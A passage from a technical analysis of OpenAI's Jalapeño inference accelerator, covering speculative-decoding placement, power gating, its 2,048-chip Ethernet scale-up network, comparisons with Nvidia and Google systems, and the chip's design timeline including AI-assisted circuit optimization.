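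OpenAI runs both models on the same chips. Shan and colleagues argue that on separate chips, communication could use up the time that drafting saves. That seems unlikely if the network is the only source of delay. Suppose each draft turn takes 0.1 milliseconds, the check takes 1.5, and each pass yields five tokens on average. On shared chips, a pass takes 2.2 milliseconds, or 0.44 per token, compared with 1.5 without drafting. Sending the guesses to another chip and the results back might add 0.1 milliseconds per pass, raising the time per token to 0.46. The exchange would have to take more than 5 milliseconds to cancel the gain. A long queue at an overloaded draft chip could cause such a delay.

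A specialized draft chip could even be faster. If it cut each draft turn to 0.02 milliseconds, the time per token would fall to 0.35 milliseconds, including the exchange. *Nvidia Inference* (2026) describes how Nvidia's LPUs, low-latency chips with fast on-chip memory, can run a draft model while GPUs run the large one. OpenAI has not shown Jalapeño's speed with drafting, so its choice of where to run the draft model has not been tested publicly.

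### Switching off what a stage doesn't need

A chip that handles every stage always has some underused blocks, such as the multipliers in small-batch decode or the memory connections in prefill. ServeTheHome reports that Jalapeño gates the blocks a stage doesn't use, so the active mix of compute, memory and networking changes during a request.

Gating can mean clock gating or power gating. Clock gating stops the clock signal to a block, so its circuits stop switching but still leak some current. Power gating cuts off the block's power supply, which also stops most of the leakage. The block then loses its data and needs time to restart, so power gating is only worthwhile during longer pauses. OpenAI has not said which method Jalapeño uses or how many watts it saves. The HBM has to stay on because it holds the weights and the KV cache. If the software mixes prefill chunks with decode steps,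 whole blocks may also rarely be idle.

OpenAI compares this with a mixed fleet, in which a chip waiting for work still draws power for its package, memory and network links. If every chip in the pool example draws 700 watts when busy and 200 when idle, the divided system uses 775 watts per unit of completed work after the shift to 55 percent prefill, including its idle chips. The single pool uses 806 watts, about 4 percent more, because its chips are less efficient. Gating would have to save 28 watts per busy chip to match the divided system, which is plausible for a 700-watt package.

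Unused capacity is a larger loss than idle power, because a data center must reserve electricity for chips whether or not they have work. With the same 100 chips, the single pool completes all 80 units, while the divided system completes 73.

Operators of divided systems can also shift power between pools. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) tested a setup with 750 watts for each prefill GPU and 450 watts for each decode GPU. But shifting power helped little when the work became decode-heavy, and moving GPUs between pools worked better.

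### The data that would settle it

Xu and colleagues provide a way to turn traffic records into a decision. Let R be the number of new prompt tokens per output token at a given moment, leaving out tokens whose keys and values are already in the cache. Let ρ be the number of tokens a chip can decode in the time it takes to prefill one. Prefill's share of the work is then

f = ρR / (1 + ρR)

An operator who sizes each pool for its 95th percentile of demand needs extra capacity equal to s = f₉₅ − f₅, the gap between the 95th and 5th percentiles of f. A single pool that loses a fraction e of its efficiency needs 1/(1 − e) times as many chips as a perfectly matched system. The divided system therefore needs fewer chips if

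s < e / (1 − e)

With a 10 percent loss, the limit is 11.1 percent. Xu and colleagues found values of s between 10.8 and 17.5 percent for four kinds of traffic, and the single pool would need fewer chips for three of them. But they calculated that lending between pools lowers the extra capacity to between 6.0 and 7.4 percent. The divided system would then need fewer chips in all four cases, unless the single pool's loss were below about 6 or 7 percent.

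Jalapeño's loss may well be that small. Separation helps GPUs partly because they need large batches of one kind of work to run efficiently, and OpenAI designed Jalapeño to run well on small batches. To measure the loss, OpenAI would need several weeks of minute-by-minute records for each product, covering new prompt tokens, output tokens, context lengths and the share of the draft model's guesses that the large model accepts. It would also need to compare Jalapeño's throughput with and without separation, under the same response limits. Because the chips are identical, OpenAI can run that test by changing the software on hardware it already has.

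## The rack and the Tomahawk network

Identical chips can serve a large model together only if they exchange data quickly. OpenAI can connect up to 2,048 Jalapeño chips in one scale-up network, a fast network that lets many accelerators work on a model as a single machine. Shan and colleagues, who give the fullest account of this hardware, report that OpenAI named the parts after curry dishes.

### From eight chips to 2,048

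Eight chips sit on a tray called Vindaloo, and 16 trays fill a rack of 128 chips. A second rack next to it contains 16 host trays, called Katsu, one for each accelerator tray. Eight PCIe cables, presumably one per chip, run across the front from each host tray to its accelerator tray. Sixteen accelerator racks, each with its host rack, form the full domain of 2,048 chips.

Each host tray has two AMD server processors, 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory and a 400-gigabit-per-second connection to the rest of the data center. At that speed, filling the HBM of the tray's eight chips with a new model would take about 37 seconds. The host's memory could hold KV caches for agents that are between steps. The cache for a 100,000-token conversation with DeepSeek R1 takes up 3.5 gigabytes, so one host could hold about 400. Copying a cache back to a chip over a PCIe link would take at least 55 milliseconds,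 while recomputing it on one chip would take more than two seconds. OpenAI has not said whether it uses the hosts this way.

Shan and colleagues put power draw in production at about 130 kilowatts for the accelerator rack and 31 for the host rack, or roughly 160 together. That is 1.02 kilowatts per chip for the accelerator rack alone and 1.26 with the host rack included. The 128 packages draw at most 90 of the accelerator rack's 130 kilowatts. The rest presumably goes to switches, optics, cooling and losses in power conversion.

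The 300 megawatts that OpenAI is negotiating for in Texas would therefore supply at most about 240,000 chips, well below the 430,000 calculated from the package rating alone. If OpenAI has to reserve the 50 kilowatts it provisions for each host rack, the number falls to about 213,000. Power for cooling the building would lower it further.

Celestica designed the system with OpenAI. In July, Celestica (2026) told investors that OpenAI was the previously unnamed buyer of its custom racks. It expected to deliver the first ones later in the year and to start mass production in 2027. The company's finance chief said it had planned enough factory capacity for 2027 and that materials were the constraint.

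### Six switches in every rack

A network switch reads the address on each packet of data and forwards the packet to the right output. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 can forward 102.4 terabits per second. According to HardwareNation, a hardware reseller, the switch has 512 ports and can join 512 accelerators in a single layer of switches.

Each Jalapeño rack has six of these switches for traffic among its own chips. Every chip can send 600 gigabytes (4.8 terabits) per second over this local tier and receive as much at the same time. The totals match exactly:

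128 chips × 4.8 Tb/s = 614.4 Tb/s = 6 switches × 102.4 Tb/s

Each chip has 24 local lanes of 200 gigabits per second, four to each switch, so 128 chips fill all 512 of a switch's ports. Four lanes together carry 800 gigabits per second, which may be why Shan and colleagues refer to "800G" lanes.

Any two chips in a rack are therefore only one switch apart. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* points out that each doubling of a switch's bandwidth lets one switch replace six. One 512-port switch replaces four 256-port switches that connect to the accelerators and two more that connect those four. Jalapeño's rack benefits less because it has only 128 chips to connect, so OpenAI could have used 12 switches with half the bandwidth in parallel and still kept every pair of chips one switch apart.

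Every lane needs one pair of copper wires in each direction. The local tier uses 6,144 pairs per rack, and the lanes that lead to other racks bring the total to 8,192. The pairs run through a cable backplane like the one in Nvidia's racks. Converge Digest (2026) reports that OpenAI's Richard Ho, speaking at an optics industry forum in Los Angeles, called copper simple, inexpensive and reliable inside a rack. But copper carries faster signals over shorter distances, so links between racks need optical fiber.

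Power is probably not the main argument against using fiber everywhere. Ho suggested that the current type of optical link may not get much below 5 picojoules per bit. At that level, a chip's 32 lanes would together use 32 watts at full speed, about 5 percent of the package rating. Today's optical modules use more power than that. Ho also stressed how quickly staff can replace failed parts.

### Between the racks

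The local switches have no free ports, so traffic that leaves the rack goes through separate switches. Each accelerator's remaining eight lanes run to two more switch trays and provide 200 gigabytes (1.6 terabits) per second. Shan and colleagues think that each of these trays contains two Tomahawk 6 chips. The rack would then have 409.6 terabits per second of switching for this global tier, half connected to its own accelerators and half to the other racks. On the links to other racks, optical transceivers convert the electrical signals to light. Each transceiver carries 1.6 terabits per second, so a rack needs 128 of them, one per accelerator.

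OpenAI calls the whole network a "half-flattened" two-level Clos, according to ServeTheHome. In a two-level Clos network, the accelerators connect to a lower layer of switches, and an upper layer connects those switches to one another. This lets each accelerator use its full bandwidth to reach any other, but it requires many switches. If all 32 lanes from each of the 2,048 accelerators passed through both layers, the domain would need 384 Tomahawk 6 switch chips. OpenAI uses 96 for the local tier and, if Shan and colleagues are right, 64 for the global tier.

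Flattening a network generally means removing a layer of switches. Published accounts of the talk do not define "half-flattened", but it probably means that three-quarters of each chip's bandwidth stays within a single layer of switches inside the rack and the other quarter goes to other racks.

Shan and colleagues think the fibers connecting the racks pass through an optical circuit switch in every rack. OpenAI has not confirmed this inference, and an upper layer of 32 more Tomahawk 6 chips would also fit its description. An optical circuit switch redirects beams of light, often with tiny mirrors, without reading packets. It uses little power and works at any data rate, but changing a connection typically takes milliseconds, which is far too long to route packets one by one.

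The two designs would handle uneven traffic differently. Without an upper layer of packet switches, each rack has to divide its 128 transceivers among 15 other racks, which gives each pair of racks about eight transceivers, or 1.6 terabytes per second. This is enough if the traffic spreads evenly. But if a rack needed to send everything to one other rack, it could use only about a fifteenth of its bandwidth on the direct route until the optical switches rearranged the links. An upper layer would avoid this limit.

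Shan and colleagues also describe the global tier as "rail-only", with eight rails, which are parallel networks with no links between them. The eight rails could correspond to the eight global lanes on each chip or to the eight chips on each tray. In the first case, each chip connects to all eight rails and can reach every other chip directly. In the second, each chip connects to only one rail, so the third chip on a tray can directly reach only the third chips in other racks, and its data must cross the local tier first to reach any other chip.

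### Why tensor parallelism gets the faster tier

OpenAI reserves the faster local tier mainly for tensor parallelism and uses the slower one for expert parallelism. Tensor parallelism moves more data. For each token, adding the partial results of n chips and returning the total to all of them moves as much data as 2(n − 1) copies of the token's list of numbers. With 32 chips and the usual two exchanges per layer, that is 124 copies per layer. In expert parallelism, a token that uses eight experts moves only 16 copies' worth of data, with eight copies sent to the experts and eight results returned.

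The chips also have less opportunity to do other work during a tensor-parallel exchange, because the next multiplication needs the total from that exchange. Suppose eight Jalapeño chips decode for 100 users of the invented 100-billion-weight model from the first section, and each token's list has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits. Reading the weights and caches takes 1.6 milliseconds per pass. The 128 exchanges add 0.6 milliseconds at 600 gigabytes per second. At 200 gigabytes per second they would add 1.8 milliseconds, which is longer than the reading takes.

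Expert traffic can tolerate more delay because software can split a batch in half and compute one half while the other's data is on the network. The slower global tier also has enough bandwidth for DeepSeek R1, with little to spare. R1 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers and sends it to eight experts in each of 58 layers. If the chips send the lists at 8 bits per number and return the results at 16, each token requires about 10 megabytes of transfers. At that size, a chip could handle 20,000 tokens per second over the global tier. OpenAI's reported peak for R1 in the August tests works out to about 13,700 tokens per second per chip, including prompts. Running at that rate across racks would use nearly 70 percent of the global bandwidth, before allowing for uneven bursts.

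### Compared with Nvidia's NVL72

Nvidia's NVL72 systems connect 72 GPUs in one rack with NVLink, the company's own protocol. Nvidia advertises 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU for GB300 and 3.6 for Rubin, counting both directions together. The table gives the bandwidth in each direction separately, as OpenAI does.

| | Jalapeño, one rack | Jalapeño, 16 racks | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
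| Accelerators | 128 | 2,048 | 72 | 72 |
| Protocol | Ethernet | Ethernet | NVLink | NVLink |
| Bandwidth per accelerator (GB/s) | 600 | 200 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Bandwidth per rated watt (GB/s) | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.0 or 0.78 |
| HBM in the domain (TiB) | 27 | 432 | 20 | 20 |

For a model that fits in one rack, each GB300 chip's connection is 1.5 times as fast as Jalapeño's, and each Rubin chip's is three times as fast. Part of that difference comes from package size. Per watt of rated power, Jalapeño's local tier is faster than GB300's and falls between the figures for Rubin's two power settings.

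Beyond 72 GPUs, Nvidia's systems need a separate network, which provides 50 gigabytes per second per GPU in ordinary servers and 100 with the newer network cards in GB300. Jalapeño still provides 200 per chip at that scale. Tom's Hardware also compares the memory bandwidth of 128 Jalapeño chips, more than one petabyte per second, with the 576 terabytes per second of a GB300 rack, but these figures don't measure network speed.

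A pod of Google's TPU 8t has 9,600 chips (Lockwood, 2026), so a domain of 2,048 is not the largest in the industry. Google connects the chips in a three-dimensional torus, in which each chip has direct links only to its six neighbors. If the pod measures 20 by 20 by 24 chips, a message between two randomly chosen chips crosses about 16 links on average. A torus is efficient when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors, but it suits expert parallelism less well because any token may have to go to any expert.

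### What Ethernet gains and costs

Ethernet connects most computers in offices and data centers. When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership, OpenAI had already chosen Broadcom's Ethernet for both scale-up networks and the wider data center (OpenAI, 2025). In *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Scaling AI Networks with the World's First 102.4 Tbps*, Del Vecchio (2025) presented the Tomahawk 6 switch on Broadcom's behalf as an open product that works with any endpoint. By contrast, Nvidia controls NVLink.

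OpenAI can also use parts that other companies already make. Celestica sells Tomahawk 6 switches, each with 64 ports of 1.6 terabits per second, according to Converge Digest. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that AMD's Helios racks also run their scale-up traffic over Ethernet. A larger market for Ethernet hardware should bring more suppliers and lower prices. For its first system, though, OpenAI still depends on Broadcom for both the accelerator's silicon and the switches.

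Ethernet's drawback is that engineers designed it for long, unpredictable networks. A standard switch may drop packets when its buffers are full, and the sender then has to detect the loss and resend them. Every packet also carries addresses and other overhead, which total 66 bytes with ordinary internet headers. This overhead takes up about 20 percent of the link when packets carry 256 bytes of data, but less than 2 percent when they carry 4,096. It therefore takes the largest share of the link when tensor-parallel messages are small, as they are during decode.

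Slides by Broadcom (2026) list several techniques for scale-up networks. With credit-based flow control, a sender transmits only after the receiver confirms it has room, so the switch doesn't have to discard packets. With link-level retry, the two ends of a cable resend a damaged packet without involving the original sender. A shorter error-correcting code reduces the time a receiver spends collecting data before checking it, and compact headers reduce overhead. OpenAI has not said which of these Jalapeño uses.

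The delay in the switch is disputed. Supporters of UALink, a rival standard for linking accelerators, put the delay at about 400 nanoseconds per switch for Ethernet and about 200 for UALink. The semiconductor blogger irrationalanalysis (2025), in *Hot Chips 2025*, rejects the comparison because Broadcom has shown much better results with Tomahawk Ultra, a low-latency Ethernet switch with half the bandwidth of Tomahawk 6.

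Even at the higher figure of 400 nanoseconds per crossing, switch delay would slow Jalapeño only slightly at its current speed. If DeepSeek R1 needs two exchanges in each of its 61 layers and each exchange crosses a switch twice, the delay adds up to about 0.1 milliseconds per token. Jalapeño's fastest result on R1 was 1.43 milliseconds per token, so halving the switch delay would save between 3 and 4 percent. If OpenAI reduced the other delays enough to reach 0.4 milliseconds per token, the same switches would account for a quarter of the time.

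### What 2,048 chips allow

OpenAI says the large domain lets a whole workload stay within one connected system. Shan and colleagues estimate that the scale-up network accounts for only about 10 percent of the system's cost. They consider that a good price for the option to run models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters, or contexts of 2 to 4 million tokens.

A single rack has enough memory for such a model, since 20 trillion parameters take up 10.6 terabytes in MXFP4 and the rack has 29.7. Spreading the model over 16 racks can make it faster, however. Suppose it has 100 layers, each with 2,048 experts, and that nearly all its weights are in those experts. A large batch uses every expert, so each chip has to read all the expert weights it holds on every pass. On one rack that is 83 gigabytes per chip, which takes 5.4 milliseconds, while on 16 racks it is 5.2 gigabytes, which takes 0.34 milliseconds.

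In exchange, the expert traffic has to use the slower tier. If each token's list has 16,384 numbers and the router picks eight experts per layer, the transfers take 0.2 milliseconds per user on each chip at 200 gigabytes per second, and 0.07 milliseconds at 600. Assuming that reading and sending don't overlap, and leaving out the KV caches, a pass with ten users per chip takes about 2.3 milliseconds on 16 racks and 6.0 on one. With 40 users per chip, it takes 8.2 milliseconds on 16 racks and 8.0 on one. The global tier therefore helps most when users want fast answers, and a single rack does as well or better for large overnight batches.

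Long contexts also favor the large domain, because racks that share one copy of the weights have more memory left for KV cache. If the same model needs 500 kilobytes of KV cache per token, about twice as much as Llama 3.1 405B, a context of 4 million tokens takes 2 terabytes, the memory of nine packages. A rack that stores its own copy of the weights has room for nine users with contexts this long, so 16 separate racks have room for 144. If all 16 share one copy, they have room for 232. Splitting one user's cache across many chips adds little traffic, because each chip sends only its partial sums.

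OpenAI's public results don't test the global tier. Its InferenceX runs on large models began with eight chips working together, the number on one tray. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI extended this to 32 chips, a quarter of a rack, within eight days.

Reliability is harder to maintain as the domain grows. If each chip, with its share of the hosts, cables and switches, fails once in five years, a model spread over 128 chips is interrupted about every two weeks. A model spread over all 2,048 would be interrupted every 21 hours. OpenAI has built in redundancy at the tray level, but has not explained how quickly a running model can be moved to a spare. It is collecting reliability data with its data center partners through January.

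## Who designed what, and how long it took

OpenAI says it and Broadcom took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the manufacturer, in nine months. The company believes this is the fastest development cycle of any high-performance, advanced ASIC. To judge that claim, readers would need to know what work must be done before tape-out and how much of it the two companies had already done when the nine months began.

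### From architecture to volume production

Chip designers begin with the architecture. They decide how many cores to include, how to attach the memory and which number formats to support, and they use software models to predict how fast real programs would run. They then write RTL (register-transfer level) code, which specifies what every register on the chip should hold after each tick of the clock.

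During verification, engineers check that the RTL does what the designers intended. They run it in simulation, compare the results with a trusted software model and prove some properties mathematically. Mistakes are quick to fix at this stage but can take months to fix after tape-out. Eventually the team freezes the RTL and accepts only essential corrections.

Physical design turns the RTL into a drawing of the chip. Software translates the RTL into logic gates, places them on the die and runs wires between them. The engineers then work on timing closure, getting every signal to arrive before the next clock tick. At 1.7 gigahertz, a tick lasts 0.59 nanoseconds. If a signal needs 0.62 nanoseconds, they can move the gates closer together, use faster gates that draw more power, or spread the work over two ticks. Each fix can disturb neighboring signals, so a large chip needs many rounds of fixes.

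After tape-out, the manufacturer makes and packages the first chips. During bring-up, the designers power them on, look for faults and get software running. If they find problems, they may order a revised version, called a stepping. Qualification checks whether the chip will survive years of use, and volume production follows.

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's slides, as ServeTheHome reports them, and from Shan and colleagues:

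| Stage | Who did it for Jalapeño | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | OpenAI | From late 2024 |
| RTL | Mainly OpenAI | From about February 2025 |
| Verification | OpenAI; Broadcom's share undisclosed | 2025 |
| Physical design | Probably Broadcom for the most part | Until November 2025 |
| Manufacturing and packaging | TSMC | From November 2025 |
| Bring-up | OpenAI | From about May 2026 |
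| Qualification | OpenAI; partners' shares undisclosed | Under way in August 2026 |
| Volume production | TSMC, through Broadcom | 2027 |

### Broadcom's share

OpenAI calls Broadcom's main contribution "silicon implementation". In the chip industry, this usually means doing the physical design, adding circuits that let a factory test each finished chip, and working with the foundry. Companies like Broadcom often supply ready-made circuits too, especially for SerDes and memory interfaces, which are hard to design and must suit a particular manufacturing process.

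The companies haven't published how they divided this work, including who laid out the matrix engines, who designed the I/O chiplet, and whether the HBM4 interface came from Broadcom's existing library. They also haven't disclosed how many Broadcom engineers took part or who owns the designs.

If Broadcom contributed circuits it had already tested in other chips, the nine months exclude the time spent developing them. Shilov says one likely reason for the speed is that Broadcom reuses logic extensively between customers. Shilov also thought the wafer resembled Broadcom's other accelerators, but the photograph was too blurred to show whether OpenAI had adapted an existing Broadcom template. The details from August make an adapted template less likely for the cores, since out-of-order execution and an L1 cache are unusual in an AI accelerator.

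Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* emphasizes Broadcom's packaging experience. Its main example is a Broadcom platform from December 2024 that stacks dies face to face and holds up to 12 HBM stacks. But Jalapeño's single compute die lies beside its memory, and nothing OpenAI has shown suggests face-to-face stacking. Broadcom's years of work on Google's TPUs, which Futurum Group also mentions, are probably more relevant.

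### Nine months, twelve or sixteen

OpenAI's nine months run from initial RTL to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025 and count about 16 months back to the first hiring in mid-2024. The two figures are compatible because they start at different points:

| From | To | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 16 |
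| Architecture concept, late 2024 | Tape-out | 11 to 13 |
| Initial RTL, about February 2025 | Tape-out | About 9 |
| Tape-out | First benchmark results, August 2026 | 9 |
| Initial RTL | First planned deployment, end of 2026 | About 22 |

Tape-out and the August results also happen to be nine months apart, which invites confusion. Shan and colleagues at one point describe those results as coming "just 9 months into the program", although the program was then about two years old. The summary of OpenAI's June announcement loosely describes the chip as going "from design to production in nine months", but Jalapeño was not in volume production in June 2026, some 16 months after the first RTL. *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026), a podcast interview with OpenAI's Richard Ho, also mentions a figure of 19 months without giving its starting point.

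Nine months understates the whole design effort, because the team already had a design under way in February 2025. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI's chip group had doubled to 40 people and expected to finish the design within a few months. Sixteen months is somewhat too long, since it includes time spent recruiting. The roughly 12 months from concept to tape-out best match the figures that outsiders give as the industry norm.

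### Testing the record

Shilov says designing an ASIC from scratch usually takes 18 to 24 months. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives the same range, often longer, for an advanced chip. Futurum Group considers that range fast for a leading accelerator. All three give rules of thumb without naming specific chips. Twelve months is a third to a half shorter than 18 to 24 months. The larger reduction matches Roach (2026), who reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, a Tom's Hardware article about Ho's account of the design, that OpenAI cut typical timelines in half.

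Two companies have published dates for their first AI chips. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that they had designed, verified, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, whereas Jalapeño was only just reaching OpenAI's laboratory 15 months after its first RTL. Tesla's self-driving chip took about 18 months from the first hires in February 2016 to tape-out in August 2017, compared with 16 months for Jalapeño.

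Both chips were much easier to make. The first TPU used an old 28-nanometer process and ordinary memory, and it was less than half Jalapeño's size. Tesla's chip was smaller still. Google's shorter cycle disproves the claim that Jalapeño's was the fastest of any AI processor, but OpenAI limited its claim to advanced semiconductors. That narrower claim is plausible but cannot yet be confirmed, because chipmakers rarely reveal when they wrote their first RTL. No shorter path from RTL to tape-out has been documented for a reticle-sized 3-nanometer chip with HBM4, but few have been documented at all. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, but its starting date has not been published.

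### Describing a circuit without its clock ticks

OpenAI wrote at least part of the hardware in XLS, an open-source language and set of tools that began at Google. Chris Leary, one of the three OpenAI speakers at Hot Chips, worked on XLS at Google. An engineer using XLS writes a calculation much like a software function, and a compiler divides it into clock cycles and produces the RTL. Engineers who write RTL directly decide what happens in each cycle themselves.

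A circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds a third might take 0.45 nanoseconds for the multiplication and 0.25 for the addition, or 0.70 in total. At 1.4 gigahertz, a tick lasts 0.71 nanoseconds, so the whole calculation fits into one. At 1.7 gigahertz it doesn't fit, so the circuit needs two ticks and a row of registers to hold the product in between. An engineer working in RTL would have to rewrite the circuit and adjust everything timed to receive its result a tick earlier, whereas an engineer using XLS changes the target speed and compiles again.

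The same description can also run as ordinary software, which is much faster than simulating every register, so trying an idea late in the project takes less time. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI accepted major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, long after most teams would have stopped. OpenAI repeatedly measured simulated workloads, changed the design, verified it and checked the effect on the physical layout, rather than starting with a complete specification.

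### What the AI improved

OpenAI says that AI explored possible implementations, shortened the design, measurement and verification loops, and optimized arithmetic circuits. Small arithmetic circuits suit this search because a computer can check the output for every possible input. BF16 is a 16-bit number format, so a BF16 multiplier has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible input pairs. At a million pairs per second, testing all of them takes 72 minutes. The same test of a 32-bit multiplier would take more than half a million years, so engineers have to rely on mathematical proof instead. An AI model can propose thousands of unusual BF16 circuits, and the team can discard the wrong ones and keep the smallest correct one.

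According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, OpenAI's president similarly said that the team took components people had already optimized, applied a great deal of computing power and let the model find further improvements. He spoke of "massive area reductions" but doubted that any of the optimizations were beyond human designers. The blog post *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) reasonably interprets this as a search for better parameters within a framework set by engineers.

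Shan and colleagues report that AI assistance made the matrix engine 10 percent smaller and the vector units 8 percent smaller, which is more modest than "massive" suggests. If OpenAI filled the space saved in the matrix engines with more of the same circuitry, it gained about 11 percent in peak arithmetic (1/0.9 = 1.11). That gain is valuable on a die that cannot grow larger, but it is much smaller than the performance gaps OpenAI reports between Jalapeño and its rivals.

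Sources differ in how they describe the circuits that OpenAI compared the AI's with. Brockman referred to parts that people had already optimized, ServeTheHome to a "human baseline", and Shan and colleagues to the "initial blocks". The difference matters because it is much easier to improve a first draft by 10 percent than an expert's final version. Shan and colleagues add that timing and power also improved, but that OpenAI did not specify the manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature it assumed, all of which can make a circuit look better or worse.

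### The 56 percent

ServeTheHome reports a 56 percent improvement in PPA (power, performance and area) on a BF16 multiply. It doesn't specify which of the three improved by 56 percent, or whether the figure combines them.

If it refers to area, it is compatible with the smaller matrix engine. Multipliers that shrink by 56 percent make the whole engine 10 percent smaller if they originally took up 18 percent of it:

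0.56 × 0.18 ≈ 0.10

Ten percent is a believable share for BF16 multipliers in an engine that is built mainly for 4-bit numbers and also needs adders, registers and wiring. But it could equally have come from other circuits.

Some engineers multiply power, delay and area into one score, where lower is better. If the 56 percent figure refers to such a score, the achievement would be smaller. Reducing each quantity by 24 percent would lower the product by 56 percent, because 0.76³ ≈ 0.44. If OpenAI instead meant that the new circuit scored 1.56 times as well as the old one, each quantity would only need to improve by a factor of 1.16. The 56 percent figure therefore can't be compared with the 8 and 10 percent area savings. It also doesn't mean that Jalapeño is 56 percent faster, since the chip's main formats have 4 and 8 bits and the multiplier is only one of its many circuits.

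### Agents, experts, existing designs and money

At an event held by Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, Ho described a use of AI agents that explains the shorter schedule better than smaller circuits alone do. According to Futurum Group, Ho's team starts hundreds of agents that work overnight on verification, timing closure and area. The agents read the logs, work out what went wrong, adjust the design tools' settings and try again.

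Such agents can save time even if they are no better than an engineer. Suppose a timing run takes six hours and a block needs 60 rounds. An engineer who reads the results each morning and starts one new run a day finishes in 12 working weeks. An agent that restarts the tools immediately completes four rounds a day and finishes in 15 days. The agent does not shorten each run or eliminate decisions that involve several blocks or the architecture. Ho spoke in the present tense, so his description may fit OpenAI's second chip better than its first.

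The models available in 2025 were weaker than today's. Shan and colleagues name GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that helped design the chip, but OpenAI released that model in 2026, well after the tape-out, so it could have contributed only to later revisions or to software. OpenAI credits "earlier generations" of its models with helping in design and bring-up.

OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many months AI saved in total. Brockman said the optimizations took weeks off the schedule. Jalapeño took 12 months from concept to tape-out, six to twelve months less than the usual 18 to 24. Faster verification and timing closure could account for a good part of the difference, as OpenAI suggests, but other factors could also explain it.

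One factor is the team's experience. Ho worked on several generations of Google's TPU and on Anton, a family of supercomputers for simulating molecules, according to Optica's speaker profile, *Richard Ho*. He also co-founded 0-In Design Automation, which made verification tools. A team led by people with this background knows which parts of an accelerator usually go wrong and which features it can leave out. Jalapeño also uses a weight-stationary array, a design TPU engineers know well.

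Broadcom's existing circuits and relationship with TSMC could also have saved months before anyone used an AI model. OpenAI lists both Broadcom's expertise and AI among the reasons for its speed.

Money also helps, because it pays for large simulation systems, parallel attempts at the same problem and faster service from manufacturers. Reuters reported in February 2025 that one version of a chip on this scale could cost $500 million. But money can't be the whole explanation. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own accelerators for much longer, and consider both programs unsuccessful so far.

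The evidence supports the claim that AI sped up particular tasks and saved some chip area, but it doesn't show that AI was the main reason for the nine-month schedule. Futurum Group concludes that the schedule probably depended on a combination of OpenAI's knowledge of its own models, Broadcom's technology and custom AI tools, and that losing any one of them would have brought it closer to the usual length. That seems right, though Futurum Group hasn't measured each factor's effect either.

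### From A0 to B0

The first silicon, A0, had been in OpenAI's laboratory for about three months by late August, according to Shan and colleagues, so it arrived around May 2026, six months after tape-out. According to ServeTheHome's description of OpenAI's timeline, Codex was running in early 2026 and ChatGPT soon after. These dates are consistent if a few chips arrived earlier, if the first of those runs took place in a simulator, or if "early 2026" extends into May.

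A0 worked well for a first version. In June, Axios reported that its thermal performance was better than OpenAI had expected. All the results OpenAI showed in August came from A0.

OpenAI had by then sent a revision, B0, to be manufactured. If OpenAI follows the industry's usual convention, the change of letter from A0 means that the designers changed the transistors themselves, not only the wiring above them. Shan and colleagues report that B0 has about 25 percent better performance per watt than A0, which means it uses 20 percent less energy per token. B0 was still in the factory at the time, so the 25 percent must be a projection.

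A faster clock can provide only a small part of that gain. OpenAI plans to raise it from 1.70 to 1.80 gigahertz, which would add at most 6 percent to the speed. To reach 25 percent, the chip would also have to draw 15 percent less power, though a faster clock normally increases power draw. OpenAI has not described the changes that would achieve this.

OpenAI probably intends to produce B0 in volume, since the peak rate it publishes for Jalapeño is B0's. If B0 takes as long as A0 did to get from tape-out to the laboratory, it should arrive by early 2027 at the latest. The limited number of systems that OpenAI planned for 2026 may therefore contain A0 chips.

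### Qualification and the ramp

In August, OpenAI was still carrying out production qualification. A common industry test takes 77 chips from each of three production batches and runs them at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If none of the 231 chips fails, the engineers can calculate the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)²³¹ = 0.1, so p ≈ 1%

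They can then be 90 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all chips would fail the same test. For a complicated package with six memory stacks, they also heat and cool the parts repeatedly to find weak connections. OpenAI has not published its test plan. Changes in B0 may require it to repeat some of the tests.

Production forecasts have differed since June. In OpenAI's announcement, Broadcom's Hock Tan promised the deployment of gigawatt-scale data centers "beginning in 2026". eWeek's *OpenAI Builds Its Own AI Chip in Latest Challenge to Nvidia* reported that Tan gave a slower schedule, with small prototype runs in 2026, meaningful scale in 2027 and full production in early 2028. The two schedules are compatible if "beginning" means the first few racks. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year.

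They say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts. An accelerator rack and its host rack together use about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would run 625 pairs of racks with 80,000 chips, not counting the power for cooling the building.

On this schedule, most of the first large wave of chips will arrive about two years after tape-out. Rubin systems were starting to reach customers in August 2026, ten months after Rubin's tape-out, and Broadcom first shipped Jalapeño about as soon after its own tape-out. So the months OpenAI saved in design have not yet given it a comparable lead in production, where memory supply, factory capacity and finished data centers determine the schedule.

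### The second and third generations

OpenAI's second chip was "deep in development" in August, and the third was taking shape. ServeTheHome reports that the second is meant to improve performance per watt and the third to serve fast answers at a lower cost. OpenAI has given no specifications or dates for either. In June, OpenAI was considering whether to use its own chips for training, according to Axios. Training would place heavier demands on arithmetic and on number formats with more than 4 bits, both areas where Jalapeño is comparatively weak.

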